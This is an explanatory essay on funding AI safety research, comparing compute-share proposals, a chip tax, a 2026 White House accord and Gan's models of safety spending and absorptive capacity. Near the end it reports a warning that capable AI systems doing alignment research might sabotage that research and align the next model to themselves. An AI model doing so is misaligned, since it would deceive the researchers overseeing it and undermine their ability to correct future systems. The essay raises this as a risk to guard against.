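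Some safety experiments need a company's production code, which the company won't use if publication would reveal it to competitors. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve redactions. In the long run, it prefers a limit on the risk each company creates, as judged by independent assessors, to a required share of compute for safety, because a share of compute measures effort rather than safety. But it warns that these judgments are subjective and that companies would pressure the assessors to make favorable ones.

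The think tank IFP proposes a conditional rule. Analysts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. This avoids spending heavily on a danger that may never appear, but someone has to recognize the threshold in time.

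Jones asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Gartner expects buyers to spend $528 billion on AI servers in 2026, so a 1% tax on those purchases would raise about $5 billion. Buyers have kept ordering as prices rose, so such a tax probably wouldn't slow purchases much.

| Proposal | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| At least 1% of American GDP (Jones) | More than $310 billion |
| A third of 1% of GDP, which Jones calls straightforward to justify | About $100 billion |
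| A third of AI research budgets (Bengio, Hinton and co-authors) | $32 billion to $51 billion |
| A quarter of compute (AI Futures Project), at OpenAI and Anthropic alone | About $20 billion |
| 1% tax on AI servers worldwide | About $5 billion |
| 5% of compute (AI Futures Project), at OpenAI and Anthropic alone | About $4 billion |

The most prominent commitment of 2026, a White House accord, doesn't commit companies to spending a set share on safety. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary safety commitments on September 29. These cover internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. According to Gan, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

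### Who gives up the compute

The compute for a minimum safety share can come from customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two by how much service customers lose for a given reduction in risk. Taking compute from customers leaves the pace of capability research unchanged. Taking it from capability research delays every new model, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait for better products.

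If a company can turn its research chips over to customers once the research is finished, delaying that research loses a lot, so compute for safety should come first from the share that serves customers. If it can't, some should come from capability research too. The balance also shifts toward capability research when research already takes up most of the compute, because a small cut then causes little delay. In Gan's model, capability research becomes the better source when research reaches about 64% of compute. Anthropic's accounts show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers, so by this test it would lose less by taking the compute from capability research.

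In the model, even the customer-funded version lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a milder scenario, if customers give up services worth about two months of normal use. The model assumes a single regulated company, so it leaves out companies' racing response, which makes a safety share less effective in Gan's other paper.

### Guesswork about the risk

Critics can fairly object that all these results rest on guesses that nobody can check against past cases. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Chevalier notes that some experts put the risk as low as that of a major asteroid strike.

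Jones replies, as Gilson reports, that even a 1% chance of disaster justifies economically large measures. That may be true of some spending, but in the corrected model the amount depends heavily on the assumed risk. With Jones's curve, a 1% risk justifies no spending and a 5% risk justifies 8.3% of GDP, and informed people give both estimates.

Uncertainty about how dangerous AI models are is a reason to fund research that measures the risk. Such research could save a great deal of money if the risk proves small, and could justify much larger sums if it does not. Early asteroid spending went largely to similar work, finding and tracking objects. In February 2025, astronomers put the chance that one asteroid would hit Earth as high as 3%, then ruled it out after more observation.

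### Safety work that speeds up capability

Safety research can also help companies build more capable systems. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work. To estimate the effect of its own proposal, it assumed that giving 25% of compute to safety would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5% to capability research.

At that rate, the objection matters little today. If safety takes 3.4% of a research budget, the spillover adds only about 0.7% to the capability effort. The objection would matter much more under strict limits such as the AI Futures Project's proposal, where direct capability research gets only 5% of compute and the spillover would double the capability effort. Gan similarly finds that committing to a fixed rule in advance has little downside unless safety work also advances capability.

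The spillover also varies by project. It is probably larger for training models to follow instructions than for protecting a model's weights, so a funder worried about acceleration can choose work that does little to improve products.

### How much the field can absorb

Absorptive capacity is how much extra money a field can spend before the results per dollar fall sharply. A March 2026 count found only about 373 safety staff at four leading developers. If companies gave a third of their research budgets to safety and spent a fifth of that on staff, they could hire 6,000 to 10,000 people at $1 million each. Jones's $100 billion would pay for 100,000 people at the same rate if it all went to salaries. Few people have the necessary experience, so a sudden increase on that scale would mostly raise pay or fund weak projects.

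The limit is less strict for a gradual increase. Anthropic plans to move more than 100 engineers to safety, which suggests that people trained in capability work can switch. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold in two years, although much of that money is for later years. This growth also doesn't show that results have kept pace. Government institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

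Money can be spent faster on compute than on hiring. The AI Futures Project notes that some safety research needs large amounts of compute, as does monitoring models while they run. But extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of safety progress needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute used. Under these assumptions, a fivefold increase in safety's share, from 5% to 25%, would speed up learning by only 62%.

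AI systems that do safety research could ease the shortage of safety researchers. OpenAI's researchers already use coding agents heavily, and safety researchers could use the same tools to write and run experiments. A safety budget could then pay for more research through compute, even before new staff are trained. The AI Futures Project expects more capable AI to help with alignment, but it also warns that such systems might sabotage the research and align the next model to themselves. Human researchers would still have to check the work, so the number of researchers would still limit how much could be done.

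The best time to spend on safety also depends on how useful AI becomes for safety research. In Gan's model, it is better to spend a larger share of safety compute early, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger, but the model assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. The AI Futures Project would save most of the extra time for the later stages, when AI could do far more of the research. If safety researchers can soon rely on much better AI assistants, a funder should hold some money back for them. If they can't trust those assistants, the money does more good now, while people can still do and check the work themselves.
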